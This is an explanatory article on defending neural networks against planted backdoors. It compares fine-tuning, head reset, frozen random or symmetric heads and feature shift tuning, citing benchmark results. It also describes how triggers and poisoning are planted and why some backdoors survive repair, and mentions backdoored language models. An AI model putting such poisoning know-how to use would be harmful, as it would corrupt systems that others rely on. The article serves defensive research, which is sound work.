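# Removing neural network backdoors by resetting layers and pushing weights away from the poisoned model

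## What is a backdoor, and why can clean fine-tuning leave it in place?

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour, planted in training, that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a pattern, word or style the attacker chose in advance. The network works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not expose the backdoor. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the first demonstrations on deep networks to 2017. Defences followed within a year. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how researchers test these defences, analysed 183 papers and found that nearly 60% of the methods start from an already trained network.

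Anyone who downloads a model from a public repository or pays an outside firm to train one cannot rule out a backdoor. The new owner does not want to train a replacement from scratch. The easiest repair is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a few examples the owner trusts. This needs no special tools, but it often leaves the backdoor working.

### A ten-class example

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The usual dataset for this task is CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The attacker stamps a small checkerboard patch into the lower right corner of some training images and relabels them "airplane". A network trained on this data still recognises ships and frogs, but labels them "airplane" when they carry the patch. The patch is the trigger, and "airplane" is the target class, the label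 the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive.

The poisoning rate is the number of altered examples divided by the number of all training examples. At 1%, the attacker in this example has altered 500 images. Nobody needs to tamper with the training procedure itself. As Guo and colleagues write it out, the ordinary training loss simply splits into two sums:

Σ ℓ(f(x), y) over the untouched examples + Σ ℓ(f(x̃), t) over the altered ones

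Here f is the network, ℓ the loss, y the true label, x̃ an altered image and t the target class. A large network can make both sums small at once, and the trigger is usually easy to learn. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences under common conditions, found that the loss on poisoned images fell faster than the loss on clean ones in most of the attacks it examined for learning speed.

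A higher poisoning rate does not always mean a stronger backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on handwritten digits. The training set contained 500 poisoned images, which showed the digits 0 to 4 with a white corner patch and the false label 7, along with correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. The patch turned only 9.8% of the 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s in the test set into 7s. Adding 9,000 clean, correctly labelled 0s to 4s raised this to 60.5%, even though it lowered the share of poisoned data. They suggest that the clean images provided a contrast. Before these were added, the label 7 went with the digit's shape as much as with the patch, but afterwards only the patch predicted it.

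Clean accuracy is a backdoored network's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's output, and a defender wants it low. Guo and colleagues compute ASR on images from every class except the target. In the running example, the target is "airplane", and classifying a patched airplane as "airplane" doesn't show that the trigger worked. Excluding airplanes leaves 9,000 test images, so an ASR of 99% means the network classifies 8,910 of them as airplanes.

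A network without a backdoor can still have an attack success rate (ASR) slightly above zero, because every classifier mislabels some images as the target class. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) measured ASRs of 0.6% to 4.5% on the CIFAR-10 networks they accepted as clean controls. They count a backdoor as removed when the ASR is 5% or lower.

### What the defender has, and what is missing

*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2024) describes the standard threat model, in which the defender has the network's weights and a clean set, a small collection of trusted examples. These examples might come from a data vendor, a generative model or careful filtering of online data. The defender does not know the trigger or the target class, and has no clean copy of the network for comparison. Nearly everyone in the field assumes that the defender has a clean set.

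It helps to cut the network in two. The feature extractor, written φ, consists of all layers before the last one; it turns an image x into a vector of features φ(x). The output head is the last linear layer. It holds one weight vector w for each class, and the score of a class is the inner product

w·φ(x)

The network outputs the class with the highest score. To make the network classify a patched frog as an airplane, the patch must shift the feature vector so that its product with the airplane weights exceeds its product with the weights of every other class. The backdoor therefore needs both an extractor that responds to the patch and a head that turns this response into a high airplane score, so a repair can remove the backdoor by changing either part. Vanilla fine-tuning trains all the weights on the clean set with the ordinary loss, while linear probing trains only the head.

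Suppose for a moment that the defender did know the trigger, Δ. Wei and colleagues write down what the repair should then minimise, as an average over the clean set:

ℓ(f(x), y) − ℓ(f(x + Δ), t)

The first term is the clean loss, which measures errors on ordinary images. The second is the backdoor loss, which is small when patched images receive the target label, that is, when the backdoor works. A good repair ends with a low clean loss and a high backdoor loss. (Even that does not guarantee the right answer on a patched frog, which may now come out as a cat. *BackdoorBench* scores the recovery of the true label separately, and found it harder on datasets with more classes.)

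Without Δ and t, nobody can compute the second term. What remains is

ℓ(f(x), y)

and this is exactly what vanilla fine-tuning minimises. The clean set contains no patched images, so two networks that agree on all clean images have the same clean loss, even if one of them has a perfect backdoor and the other has none. Any damage that fine-tuning does to the backdoor is a side effect. Some defences try to fill in the missing term by reconstructing a likely trigger and training against it, at a higher computing cost. The methods that follow here work without a reconstructed trigger.

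*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) gave an early reason to expect clean fine-tuning to have little effect on a backdoor. In the backdoored networks it examined, some neurons stayed dormant on clean inputs and became active only when the trigger was present. Many networks use neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative. If such a neuron outputs zero on every clean example, the gradient of the clean loss is zero for the weights leading into and out of it, so gradient descent on clean data leaves the neuron unchanged.

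Liu and colleagues' own results only partly fit this account. Clean fine-tuning cut the ASR from 99.1% to 92.1% on a traffic-sign detector and from 77% to 43.5% on a speech recogniser, but from 100% to 0% on a face recogniser. They also showed that backdoors don't need dormant neurons, by building an attack that confines clean and triggered behaviour to the same neurons. Clean training does update the relevant weights in this case, yet fine-tuning still left an ASR of 52% on the speech task and 41.9% on the traffic signs. A backdoor can therefore survive when fine-tuning updates the weights it depends on, if those updates are too small.

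Clean fine-tuning produces only small gradients in a backdoored network, because the network already classifies clean images well. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the weights of a class is the feature vector times the gap between the predicted probability and the correct one (1 for the true class, 0 for the others). When the network is right and confident, that gap is close to zero and the weights barely move. *BackdoorBench* suggests this is likely why fine-tuning works better against heavy poisoning. For one attack, the poisoned network already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly when the poisoning rate was 5%, but only 92% when it was 10%. At the 10% rate, fine-tuning had more mistakes to correct and changed the neurons' activity much more. Across attacks, the ASR that remained after fine-tuning first rose with the poisoning rate and then dropped sharply.

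### Fine-tuning and linear probing at different poisoning rates

Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) make the most direct comparison in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*. They poisoned CIFAR-10 at rates of 20%, 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.5%, trained ResNet-18 (a common 18-layer image network) on the poisoned data, and tried both repairs with 1,000 clean images, equal to 2% of the training set. They tested three learning rates for each repair and focused on settings that kept clean accuracy at about 92%.

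The experiments use four attacks. BadNets uses the checkerboard patch of the running example, with class 0 (airplane) as the target. Blended mixes a faint Hello Kitty picture into the whole image. SSBA adds an invisible pattern that differs from image to image. The label-consistent attack, LC, alters only images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. On CIFAR-10 its poisoning rate cannot exceed 10%, because the target class makes up a tenth of the data.

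Vanilla fine-tuning and linear probing both worked at high poisoning rates. Linear probing brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 5% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points, from a poisoning rate of 10% upwards for BadNets, Blended and SSBA, and already at 5% for LC. It did better than vanilla fine-tuning, although it updates only one layer.

At lower rates, 5% and below for the first three attacks and under 5% for LC, both mostly failed. These are the ASR figures of Min and colleagues for the two lowest rates, in per cent:

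| Attack | Poisoning rate | Before repair | After linear probing | After vanilla fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1% | 100 | 100 | 99.83 |
| BadNets | 0.5% | 100 | 100 | 99.07 |
| Blended | 1% | 98.12 | 98.98 | 82.36 |
| Blended | 0.5% | 92.46 | 93.72 | 75.99 |
| SSBA | 1% | 79.54 | 82.39 | 30.16 |
| SSBA | 0.5% | 50.20 | 51.67 | 12.69 |
| LC | 1% | 99.16 | 99.98 | 94.83 |
| LC | 0.5% | 100 | 100 | 99.96 |

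Linear probing raised the average attack success rate (ASR) by a point. Vanilla fine-tuning lowered the average ASR from 89.94% to 74.36%, but also reduced clean accuracy by about two points. Larger learning rates helped a little against the Blended attack, but reduced clean accuracy too much.

SSBA at 0.5% is the exception, with an ASR of 12.69% after vanilla fine-tuning. Min and colleagues attribute this to a weak attack. With so few poisoned images, the trigger worked on only half of the test images even before fine-tuning. Linear probing still left this weaker backdoor in place.

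The pattern also held for two larger networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, and for GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. The team argues that the poisoning rate matters because at low rates the features of triggered images are mixed with those of genuine target-class images, whereas at high rates they form a separate group.

The evidence that fine-tuning fails at low poisoning rates looks strong, but its success at high rates is less certain. Xu and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 at a 10% rate and ran the default defences of *BackdoorBench* on PreAct-ResNet18, a close relative of ResNet-18. Fine-tuning removed BadNets in all 11 runs. But against four other attacks, including Blended, fine-tuning and two defences based on it succeeded in only 1 of 69 runs combined. This contradicts Min and colleagues, who found Blended easy to remove at the same poisoning rate.

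The intensity of the fine-tuning may explain part of the gap. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned gently, which lowered a practically clean network's accuracy by only 0.2 points. Min and colleagues accepted larger losses, though their smaller clean set may have contributed to those. The attacker's training recipe also matters. When Xu and colleagues trained the BadNets network without the usual lowering of the learning rate towards the end, the same three defences removed the backdoor in 15 of 33 runs instead of all 33. On a separate ResNet-18 set-up with 5% poisoning, plain fine-tuning removed BadNets in one run out of eight. Clean fine-tuning therefore cannot be relied on even when the poisoning rate is above 10%.

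Most of this evidence comes from small images. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the defences in their survey had been tested on MNIST, the handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the much larger ImageNet. But the basic failure also occurs in language models. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), 17 backdoored language models still had an average ASR of 99% after one pass of clean fine-tuning.

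Liu and colleagues described in 2018 why fine-tuning can fail to remove a backdoor. Fine-tuning starts from weights the attacker chose, so the attacker only needs to choose weights close to a solution that works well on clean data and still contains the backdoor. Wei and colleagues later found that vanilla fine-tuning does tend to stop at such a solution, where clean loss and backdoor loss are both low. Liu and colleagues also noted that adding enough random noise to the weights must eventually destroy any backdoor, since in the extreme case this amounts to training from scratch, but how much noise it takes was an open question.

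Two remedies follow from this. A reset replaces part of the trained network, most simply the output head, with random weights, so clean training no longer starts with the backdoor intact. Forced departure adds a term to the loss that pushes the weights away from their poisoned values, while training on clean examples maintains accuracy.

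## Does replacing the output head remove the backdoor?

Replacing the output head removes some backdoors, but many survive it. The feature extractor beneath the new head still contains the attacker's weights, and it may still give an image of a frog with the trigger patch the features of an airplane. Whether the backdoor survives therefore depends on how much the retraining after the reset changes the extractor.

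Min and colleagues tested two repairs that both start by keeping the trained extractor and overwriting the head's weights with random numbers. The network then classifies at about chance level until training on the clean set restores its accuracy. In FT-init, this training updates every weight in both the head and the extractor. In FE-tuning (FE stands for feature extractor), it updates only the extractor, and the head keeps its random weights permanently.

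The team first tried freezing the old head and training the extractor beneath it. The features changed too little, probably because the old head already fitted them.

### Earlier uses of head reset

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) tested the same recipe five years before FT-init, as an attack on watermarks. A watermark in this paper is a backdoor that the owner plants to prove ownership. It consists of 100 abstract images with randomly chosen labels, which only the watermarked network reproduces. The simulated thief had as many examples and training passes as the original training had used. Watermarks present from the start of training survived a head reset followed by retraining of all layers, with roughly the same accuracy on the abstract images. Watermarks added to an already trained network were weaker, and the reset and retraining damaged them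 badly on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

*Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning* (Qin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used the reset as a defence. In federated learning, many clients train a shared network without pooling their data, and in personalized versions each client keeps part of the network private. One malicious client poisoned half of its images, about 0.55% of all training data. FedRep, a personalized version in which every client has its own output head, kept the ASR below 20% for the Blended attack and below 10% for the other attacks. The honest clients' heads had trained only on clean images, so they had never learned to connect the trigger with the target class.

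This led to a repair called Simple-Tuning. After federated training ends, each client resets the head and retrains it with the extractor frozen. On a ResNet-18 from ordinary federated training, this lowered the ASR from 97.5% to 47.2% for Blended and from 89.2% to 39.3% for BadNets. On a small convolutional network, the ASR after the repair was 13.8% for Blended and 6.4% for BadNets. Clean accuracy rose slightly in all four cases. Training the ResNet-18's head without resetting it left the ASR at 97.4% for Blended and 90.1% for BadNets, so the reduction depended on the reset.

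For the Blended attack on ResNet-18, the trigger still worked on almost half of the images even though the new head had never trained on a poisoned example, so the remaining backdoor effect must come from the extractor.

### A two-feature example

Suppose an extractor produces two features and there are two classes, airplane and frog. The extractor maps clean airplanes to (3, 0) and clean frogs to (0, 3). The poisoned head has weights (1, 0) for airplane and (0, 1) for frog. A clean airplane then scores 3 for airplane and 0 for frog, and a clean frog scores the reverse.

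In the worst case for the defender, the extractor maps a patched frog to (3, 0) too. The defender resets the head and trains a new one, which has weights (1, 0) for airplane and (0, 2) for frog. This head classifies both kinds of clean image correctly, but it scores the patched frog 3 for airplane and 0 for frog. A head computes its scores from the feature vector alone, and here the patched frog and the airplane have the same vector, so every head that classifies airplanes correctly must also classify the patched frog as an airplane.

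Now suppose that the extractor maps the patched frog to (4, 3), a point where no clean images lie. The poisoned head gives it a score of 4 for airplane and 3 for frog, so the backdoor works. The new head gives it 4 for airplane and 6 for frog, so the backdoor is gone even though the extractor has not changed. This is partly luck, because the clean images do not determine how the network classifies such a point. A head with the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) fits the clean images just as well, but it gives the patched frog 8 for airplane and 6 for frog, so the backdoor still works.

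Suppose the new head's random weights are (−1, 1) for airplane and (1, 0) for frog. With the old features, a clean airplane scores −3 for airplane and 3 for frog, and a clean frog scores 3 for airplane and 0 for frog, so both are misclassified. FT-init can correct this by turning the head's weights back towards the existing features, leaving the extractor nearly unchanged. FE-tuning keeps the head frozen, so it can lower the clean loss only by moving the features, for example by sending airplanes to (0, 3) and frogs to (3, 0). A patched frog that stayed at (3, 0) would then be classified as a frog.

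The gradient shows how strong the push is. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the feature vector is

Σ (p_c − y_c) w_c

where the sum runs over the classes c, p_c is the predicted probability of class c, y_c is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and w_c is the weight vector of class c. Under the poisoned head, a clean airplane has a probability of 95% of being an airplane, and the gradient has a length of 0.07. Under the random head the probability is 0.25% and the length is 2.2, more than thirty times as much.

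FE-tuning can still fail, because the extractor might swap its two features in its last layer. This would move the clean airplanes to (0, 3) and the clean frogs to (3, 0), as the new head requires. It would also move the patched frog from (3, 0) to (0, 3), together with the airplanes. A frozen random head forces the extractor to change, but not to separate patched frogs from airplanes.

### Do triggered images lie among the target class?

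Min and colleagues claim that the features of triggered and clean images mix at low poisoning rates. They base this on plots of half the CIFAR-10 test set, with and without the Blended trigger. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the triggered images formed their own cluster. At 1%, they lay among the clean images of the target class and remained there after either vanilla fine-tuning or FT-init. FE-tuning clearly separated them from the clean images.

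These plots use t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points in two dimensions. It first computes how likely each pair of points is to be neighbours in the original space, using a scale that adapts to how crowded each region is. It then searches for two-dimensional positions that reproduce these likelihoods as closely as possible. The plot therefore mostly preserves which points are near each other, and distances on it mean little.

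Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE displays clusters when the original clusters are round and far enough apart, but clusters in a plot are not reliable evidence of clusters in the data. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved that data with almost no separation can produce exactly the same plot as data with strong clusters. Adding one constant to all squared distances between points leaves the plot unchanged. It preserves the order of the neighbours but makes the gaps between clusters tiny compared with the distances inside them. They also found that t-SNE often draws distant outliers into the nearest large cluster.

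t-SNE can also fail to show real clusters. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, found real datasets with clear groups that t-SNE did not display, even with other settings or better optimization.

The separate cluster at 10% is fair evidence that the nearest neighbours of triggered images are mostly other triggered images, though it does not show how far they are from the airplanes. The mixture at 1% is weaker evidence, because the triggered images may differ from airplanes in a direction that the two-dimensional plot does not show. A more direct test would measure distances in the full feature space, or train a linear classifier on the features to separate triggered images from clean airplanes.

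Qin and colleagues made t-SNE plots of a FedRep extractor's features and found most of the triggered images in a single cluster, although the poisoning rate was only 0.55%. This suggests that a low rate does not always mix the features of triggered and clean images, though federated training may account for the result. The failure of linear probing does not prove that the features are mixed either. In the Simple-Tuning experiments, training the old head did not lower the ASR even where a new head on the same extractor halved it. The old head had little to correct on clean images, which is also how *BackdoorBench* explains the effect of the poisoning rate on fine-tuning.

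### Results on CIFAR-10 at low poisoning rates

The averages below come from Min and colleagues and cover BadNets, Blended, SSBA and LC at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%. All figures are percentages.

| Repair | Output head | Feature extractor | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Old | Old | 89.94 | 94.68 |
| Linear probing | Old, trainable | Frozen | 90.91 | 94.35 |
| Vanilla fine-tuning | Old, trainable | Trainable | 74.36 | 92.61 |
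| FT-init | Random, trainable | Trainable | 52.60 | 93.64 |
| FE-tuning | Random, frozen | Trainable | 15.11 | 91.81 |

Compared with vanilla fine-tuning, resetting the head before fine-tuning the whole network (FT-init) lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) by about 22 points and raised clean accuracy by one point. Freezing the new head lowered the ASR by a further 37 points but also lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points. The percentage drops in the paper's text do not match this table. The comparison between FT-init and vanilla fine-tuning is not perfectly controlled, because the team tried learning rates of up to 0.03 for vanilla fine-tuning and used 0.01 for FT-init.

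The averages hide large differences between attacks and poisoning rates. FT-init left BadNets with an ASR of 16.72% at the 1% poisoning rate but 79.32% at 0.5%. FE-tuning brought the ASR of BadNets, Blended and SSBA below 9% at both rates, but left LC with an ASR of 64.97% at 1% and 22.22% at 0.5%. LC puts its trigger on real airplanes, so the extractor's response to the trigger may be tied more closely to airplane features. This is a guess, and it does not explain why LC was easier to remove at the lower rate.

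### Other datasets and networks

On other datasets, the same two repairs range from nearly useless to nearly perfect. The next table gives average ASR and then clean accuracy, both in per cent, for poisoning rates of 5% or less. The CIFAR-10 row covers more attacks than the averages above do. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, and its network was a Swin Transformer, an image network pretrained on the much larger ImageNet.

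| Dataset and network | Before repair | FT-init | FE-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.81 / 94.06 | 43.90 / 93.43 | 11.75 / 91.50 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 82.13 / 97.40 | 67.04 / 97.29 | 43.87 / 95.19 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, pretrained Swin | 95.41 / 85.22 | 1.90 / 80.38 | 0.01 / 71.51 |

On the GTSRB traffic signs, FE-tuning's result depended almost entirely on the attack. It left an ASR of at most 7.41% for BadNets, but between 81.93% and 96.10% for Blended. FT-init left BadNets fully working at the 0.5% poisoning rate. With both methods, the ASR rose again as training continued, which the team interprets as the old backdoor features gradually recovering.

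A likely but untested reason is that the extractor can work with a new head on GTSRB without losing its old features, which may resemble the swap in the two-feature example. Clean accuracy against Blended stayed around 97% to 99% after FE-tuning, so the extractor had learned a good arrangement of features for clean signs, and the trigger response apparently carried over to that arrangement.

The success on Tiny-ImageNet may have more to do with how the attacker planted the backdoor. The team trained a clean pretrained Swin on poisoned data for only 10 passes, at a learning rate of 0.001. The repairs ran for 20 passes at five times that rate, on a clean set equal to 5% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, the poisoned training ran for 100 passes with a starting rate of 0.1, while the repairs used a tenth of that rate and 2% of the data. The Tiny-ImageNet backdoor was therefore probably shallower,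 and the repair relatively stronger. The CIFAR-100 results fit this explanation, since FT-init left an average ASR of 0.38% with the same kind of pretrained network.

FE-tuning's loss of almost 14 points of clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet probably comes from the frozen head. Each of the 200 classes gets a random weight vector, and the extractor must rearrange its pretrained features to match these vectors using about 25 clean images per class. On CIFAR-10, with ten classes and about 100 clean images per class, the loss was only 2.6 points. On CIFAR-100, again with about 25 images per class, it was 13 points. The number of classes, the network and the clean set all changed together, so these experiments cannot separate their effects.

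FE-tuning's results also varied with the architecture. On CIFAR-10, it left an average ASR of 14.30% on ResNet-50 and 5.26% on DenseNet-161, against about 35% for FT-init on both. On VGG19, an older design, FE-tuning did worse than FT-init, leaving 52.58% against 40.69%. This may be because VGG19 ends in several linear layers instead of one, so resetting only the last layer would leave the attacker's weights in the others.

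### A rerun by another team

Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, reran both repairs on CIFAR-10 as baselines for a new attack and averaged the results over 50 random seeds. The table compares their ASR figures, in per cent, with those from 2023, all at a poisoning rate of 1%.

| Dataset and attack | FT-init, 2023 | FT-init, 2026 | FE-tuning, 2023 | FE-tuning, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 16.72 | 5.02 | 3.18 | 1.37 |
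| CIFAR-10, Blended | 61.23 | 57.35 | 8.50 | 9.63 |
| CIFAR-10, SSBA | 21.04 | 18.74 | 5.58 | 5.28 |
| GTSRB, BadNets | 99.88 | 7.48 | 0.02 | 5.11 |
| GTSRB, Blended | 93.25 | 41.28 | 88.66 | 69.51 |
| GTSRB, SSBA | 82.78 | 81.61 | 77.68 | 80.03 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, BadNets | 1.24 | 9.38 | 0.00 | 3.21 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Blended | 0.00 | 47.19 | 0.00 | 10.82 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SSBA | 0.07 | 18.73 | 0.01 | 5.62 |

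The two teams' CIFAR-10 results agree well, and both found FE-tuning unreliable on GTSRB. Wang and colleagues did not reproduce the near-perfect results on Tiny-ImageNet, but they used a large version of Swin and a clean set of 2% instead of 5%. Their repairs also lost less clean accuracy, about five points for FE-tuning and two for FT-init, so they may have changed the network less.

It is not certain which procedures they ran, because their main text describes both repairs correctly but their appendix says that both train only the last layer. The close match on CIFAR-10 suggests that the main text is right. If the appendix were right, FT-init would have been Simple-Tuning, and a higher ASR on Tiny-ImageNet would not be surprising.

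The two teams also disagree about why backdoors survive. Min and colleagues think a backdoor is hard to remove when triggered images lie among clean ones. Wang and colleagues argue that such a backdoor is easy to remove because clean training corrects that region. Their own attack instead steers triggered images to where clean data is sparse, and it kept an ASR above 99% after FT-init on CIFAR-10.

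The two-feature example allows both outcomes. If triggered images share the features of airplanes, no new head can remove the backdoor, but training that changes the extractor may separate triggered images from airplanes. If the features of triggered images lie far from those of all clean images, a new head can remove the backdoor, but nothing in the clean set ensures that it will, so separation alone does not predict success.

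### A frozen head with a better shape

If a random frozen head lowers accuracy because its weight vectors point in awkward directions, a more regular head might lower it less. Gu, Javidi and colleagues (2024) proposed such a head in *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*, based on the observation that long training pushes the head's weight vectors and the average features of each class towards the same symmetrical arrangement. This is called neural collapse. All the vectors have equal length, and the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K − 1) for K classes, or −1/9 for ten. In their experiments, poisoning disturbed this symmetry, partly by making the target class's vector shorter than the others.

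The proposed repair, ETF-FT, replaces the head with a randomly rotated copy of the symmetrical arrangement, freezes it and trains the extractor. It differs from FE-tuning only in using a more orderly head. On PreAct-ResNet18 with a 10% poisoning rate, ETF-FT used a clean set of 5% of the training data to lower the ASR of BadNets from 95.06% to 2.85% and raise clean accuracy from 88.95% to 91.77%. Vanilla fine-tuning left the ASR at 10.03% on average, and its results varied widely between runs.

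The advantage was clearest for TrojanNN, an attack that designs its trigger around particular neurons. On a vision transformer, the ASR was still 100% after vanilla fine-tuning, while ETF-FT reduced it to 10.76% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points. ETF-FT also worked when the attacker had trained the poisoned network with a symmetrical head from the start, reducing the ASR to 2.56%. It was less dependable when the trigger was a photo filter that blurs and greys the whole image. The ASR averaged 14.9%, with a standard deviation of 20.7 points, and clean accuracy fell by about eight points.

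Symmetry did not prevent the drop in accuracy either. Against BadNets on the vision transformer, clean accuracy fell from 95.43% to 91.99% with the 5% clean set and to 87.55% with a 1% set, on a task with only ten classes. Gu and colleagues also poisoned these networks at a 10% rate, so their ETF-FT results do not cover the low rates where FT-init struggles. To reduce the drop, Min and colleagues instead used feature shift tuning, which lets the new head train but penalizes alignment with the old one.

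## How does feature shift tuning work, and how well?

Feature shift tuning (FST) adds a penalty to FT-init that discourages the new head from aligning with the old one. Min and colleagues reported average attack success rates (ASRs) below 1% after FST on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny-ImageNet. One later comparison found similar ASRs, but others found that some standard backdoors still worked on every triggered image after FST.

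### The objective and the algorithm

FST minimises

average of ℓ(f(x), y) over the clean set + α⟨w, w_old⟩, with ‖w‖ = ‖w_old‖

Here w is the list of all the new head's weights, and w_old is the corresponding list for the poisoned head. The inner product ⟨w, w_old⟩ multiplies each new weight by the old weight in the same position and sums the results. The number α sets the strength of the penalty.

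Both heads have the same length, C, so their inner product is C² times the cosine of the angle between them. It equals C² if the new head matches the old one, 0 if the two are perpendicular, and −C² if they point in opposite directions. It also equals C² minus half the squared distance between the heads, so lowering it moves the new head away from the old one.

Resetting the head to random weights is enough to make it almost perpendicular to the poisoned one. The head of a ResNet-18 for ten classes has 5,120 weights, and the cosine between two random lists of that length is typically about 0.01. The penalty keeps the head from returning to the poisoned direction during retraining, as it can in FT-init, and pushes it towards the opposite direction.

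The algorithm has six steps:

1. Store the old head, fill the new one with random numbers and keep the trained extractor.
2. Draw a small batch of clean images.
3. Compute the gradient of the clean loss for the extractor's weights. The penalty does not contain these weights, so it adds nothing here.
4. Compute the gradient for the head, which is the gradient of the clean loss plus α·w_old.
5. Move all weights a small step against their gradients.
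6. Multiply the head by ‖w_old‖/‖w‖, which restores its length and keeps its direction. This is the projection.

Steps 2 to 6 repeat for 10 passes over the clean set on CIFAR-10 and 15 on GTSRB, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The clean set was 2% of the training data for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and 5% for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The team used a much smaller α on Tiny-ImageNet and CIFAR-100 (0.001) than on GTSRB (0.1) or CIFAR-10 (0.2).

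Without the projection, the penalty has no lower limit, because a head equal to −k·w_old has a penalty of −αkC², which keeps falling as k grows. Once the extractor has adapted to the reversed head, a larger k does not raise the clean loss on correctly classified images, so the head can grow until the penalty dominates training. Min and colleagues compared runs with and without the projection. Training with it settled within a few passes, and the two kinds of run differed most clearly in clean accuracy. They fixed the new head's length at that of the old head to avoid another setting to tune.

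### Why does a penalty on the head move the features?

The defender cannot observe the features of triggered images, so Min and colleagues use the old head as a proxy for them. Training fitted the old head's weights to the poisoned extractor's features, so a very different head should need different features. Min and colleagues present this as a plausible choice but do not prove it.

Neural collapse gives the idea some support, because it aligns each class's weight vector with that class's average features. But the proxy is rough. At a 1% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the 500 poisoned images make up about 9% of the images labelled "airplane", so the average airplane feature mostly reflects real airplanes.

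The penalty acts only on the head, but the two-feature example shows how the clean loss then changes the extractor to suit the new head. The old head has weights (1, 0) for airplane and (0, 1) for frog, and the penalty is lowest for the reversed head, (−1, 0) and (0, −1). With the old features, a clean airplane at (3, 0) now scores −3 for airplane and 0 for frog, so the network misclassifies it. The clean loss can fall if the head turns back, but that raises the penalty. It can also fall if the extractor moves airplanes to (0, 3), where they score 0 for airplane and −3 for frog.

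The penalty also keeps working after the gradient of the clean loss has nearly vanished, because the term α·w_old stays the same size throughout.

### Does a distant head guarantee a different network?

A distant head does not guarantee a different network. Suppose that the head changes from w to −w and the extractor changes from φ(x) to −φ(x). Then

(−w)·(−φ(x)) = w·φ(x)

for every image x, with or without a trigger. The penalty has reached its lowest possible value, yet every score is the same as before and the backdoor works perfectly.

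In many image networks, the extractor cannot make this exact change. The features of a ResNet-18, for example, are averages of ReLU outputs, which are never negative, so the features cannot be negative either.

A variant of the sign flip can still work when features are non-negative. Suppose the extractor subtracts each old feature from 4. Clean airplanes move from (3, 0) to (1, 4), clean frogs from (0, 3) to (4, 1), and a patched frog from (4, 3) to (0, 1). Under the reversed head, a clean airplane scores −1 for airplane and −4 for frog, instead of 3 and 0. Every score falls by 4, so the predicted probabilities don't change. The patched frog scores 0 for airplane and −1 for frog, so the backdoor still works.

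A Swin Transformer can make even the exact flip, because its extractor ends with a normalization layer that multiplies each feature by one trainable number and adds another. Reversing the signs of all these numbers reverses the sign of every feature.

So if FST removes a backdoor, part of the reason must be how training on clean images changes the extractor. Suppose the extractor has a third feature that responds only to the patch. Clean airplanes are at (3, 0, 0), clean frogs at (0, 3, 0) and patched frogs at (0, 3, 5). The old head has weights (1, 0, 1) for airplane and (0, 1, 0) for frog, so a patched frog scores 5 for airplane and 3 for frog.

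The third feature is inactive on clean images, so linear probing and vanilla fine-tuning leave its airplane weight at 1. FT-init replaces the weight with a random number that fine-tuning then doesn't change, so the result depends on chance. FST pushes the weight towards −1, because α·w_old acts on every weight that was nonzero in the old head, including weights for features that clean images never activate.

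Suppose the new head is fully reversed and the extractor has swapped its first two features to match. Clean airplanes are now at (0, 3, 0) and clean frogs at (3, 0, 0), and the network classifies both correctly. If the swap carries over to patched frogs, they are at (3, 0, 5) and score −8 for airplane and 0 for frog. The backdoor no longer works, although the extractor still responds just as strongly to the patch.

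To restore the backdoor, the extractor would also have to reverse its response to the patch. For instance, the third feature could be high on all clean images and drop to zero when the patch appears. The objective allows the sign flip, but it is unlikely in practice because the clean loss does not reward that drop. This argument is weaker when the trigger uses the same features as real airplanes. Rebuilding those features can then lower the clean loss, and the trigger's effect may return with them.

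### How strong is the penalty in practice?

On CIFAR-10, the penalty can move such an unused weight by about 1.4 times its old value, which is enough to reverse its sign. This is a rough estimate from the published settings, assuming a constant learning rate and measured before the projection rescales the head. With 1,000 clean images in batches of 128, there are 8 updates per pass and 80 in total. The learning rate is 0.01, α is 0.2, and momentum of 0.9 makes a steady push about ten times as large.

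On Tiny-ImageNet, the learning rate and α are both 0.001. With 5,000 clean images, batches of 32, 15 passes and the same momentum, the pushes add up to only about 2% of the old weight. FST is then almost the same as FT-init with a projection. Its average ASR was only 1.7 points lower than FT-init's, and its clean accuracy was 0.7 points lower. The low ASR on Tiny-ImageNet is therefore weak evidence that the penalty helps. The CIFAR-10 and GTSRB results are much more informative, because FT-init failed on both.

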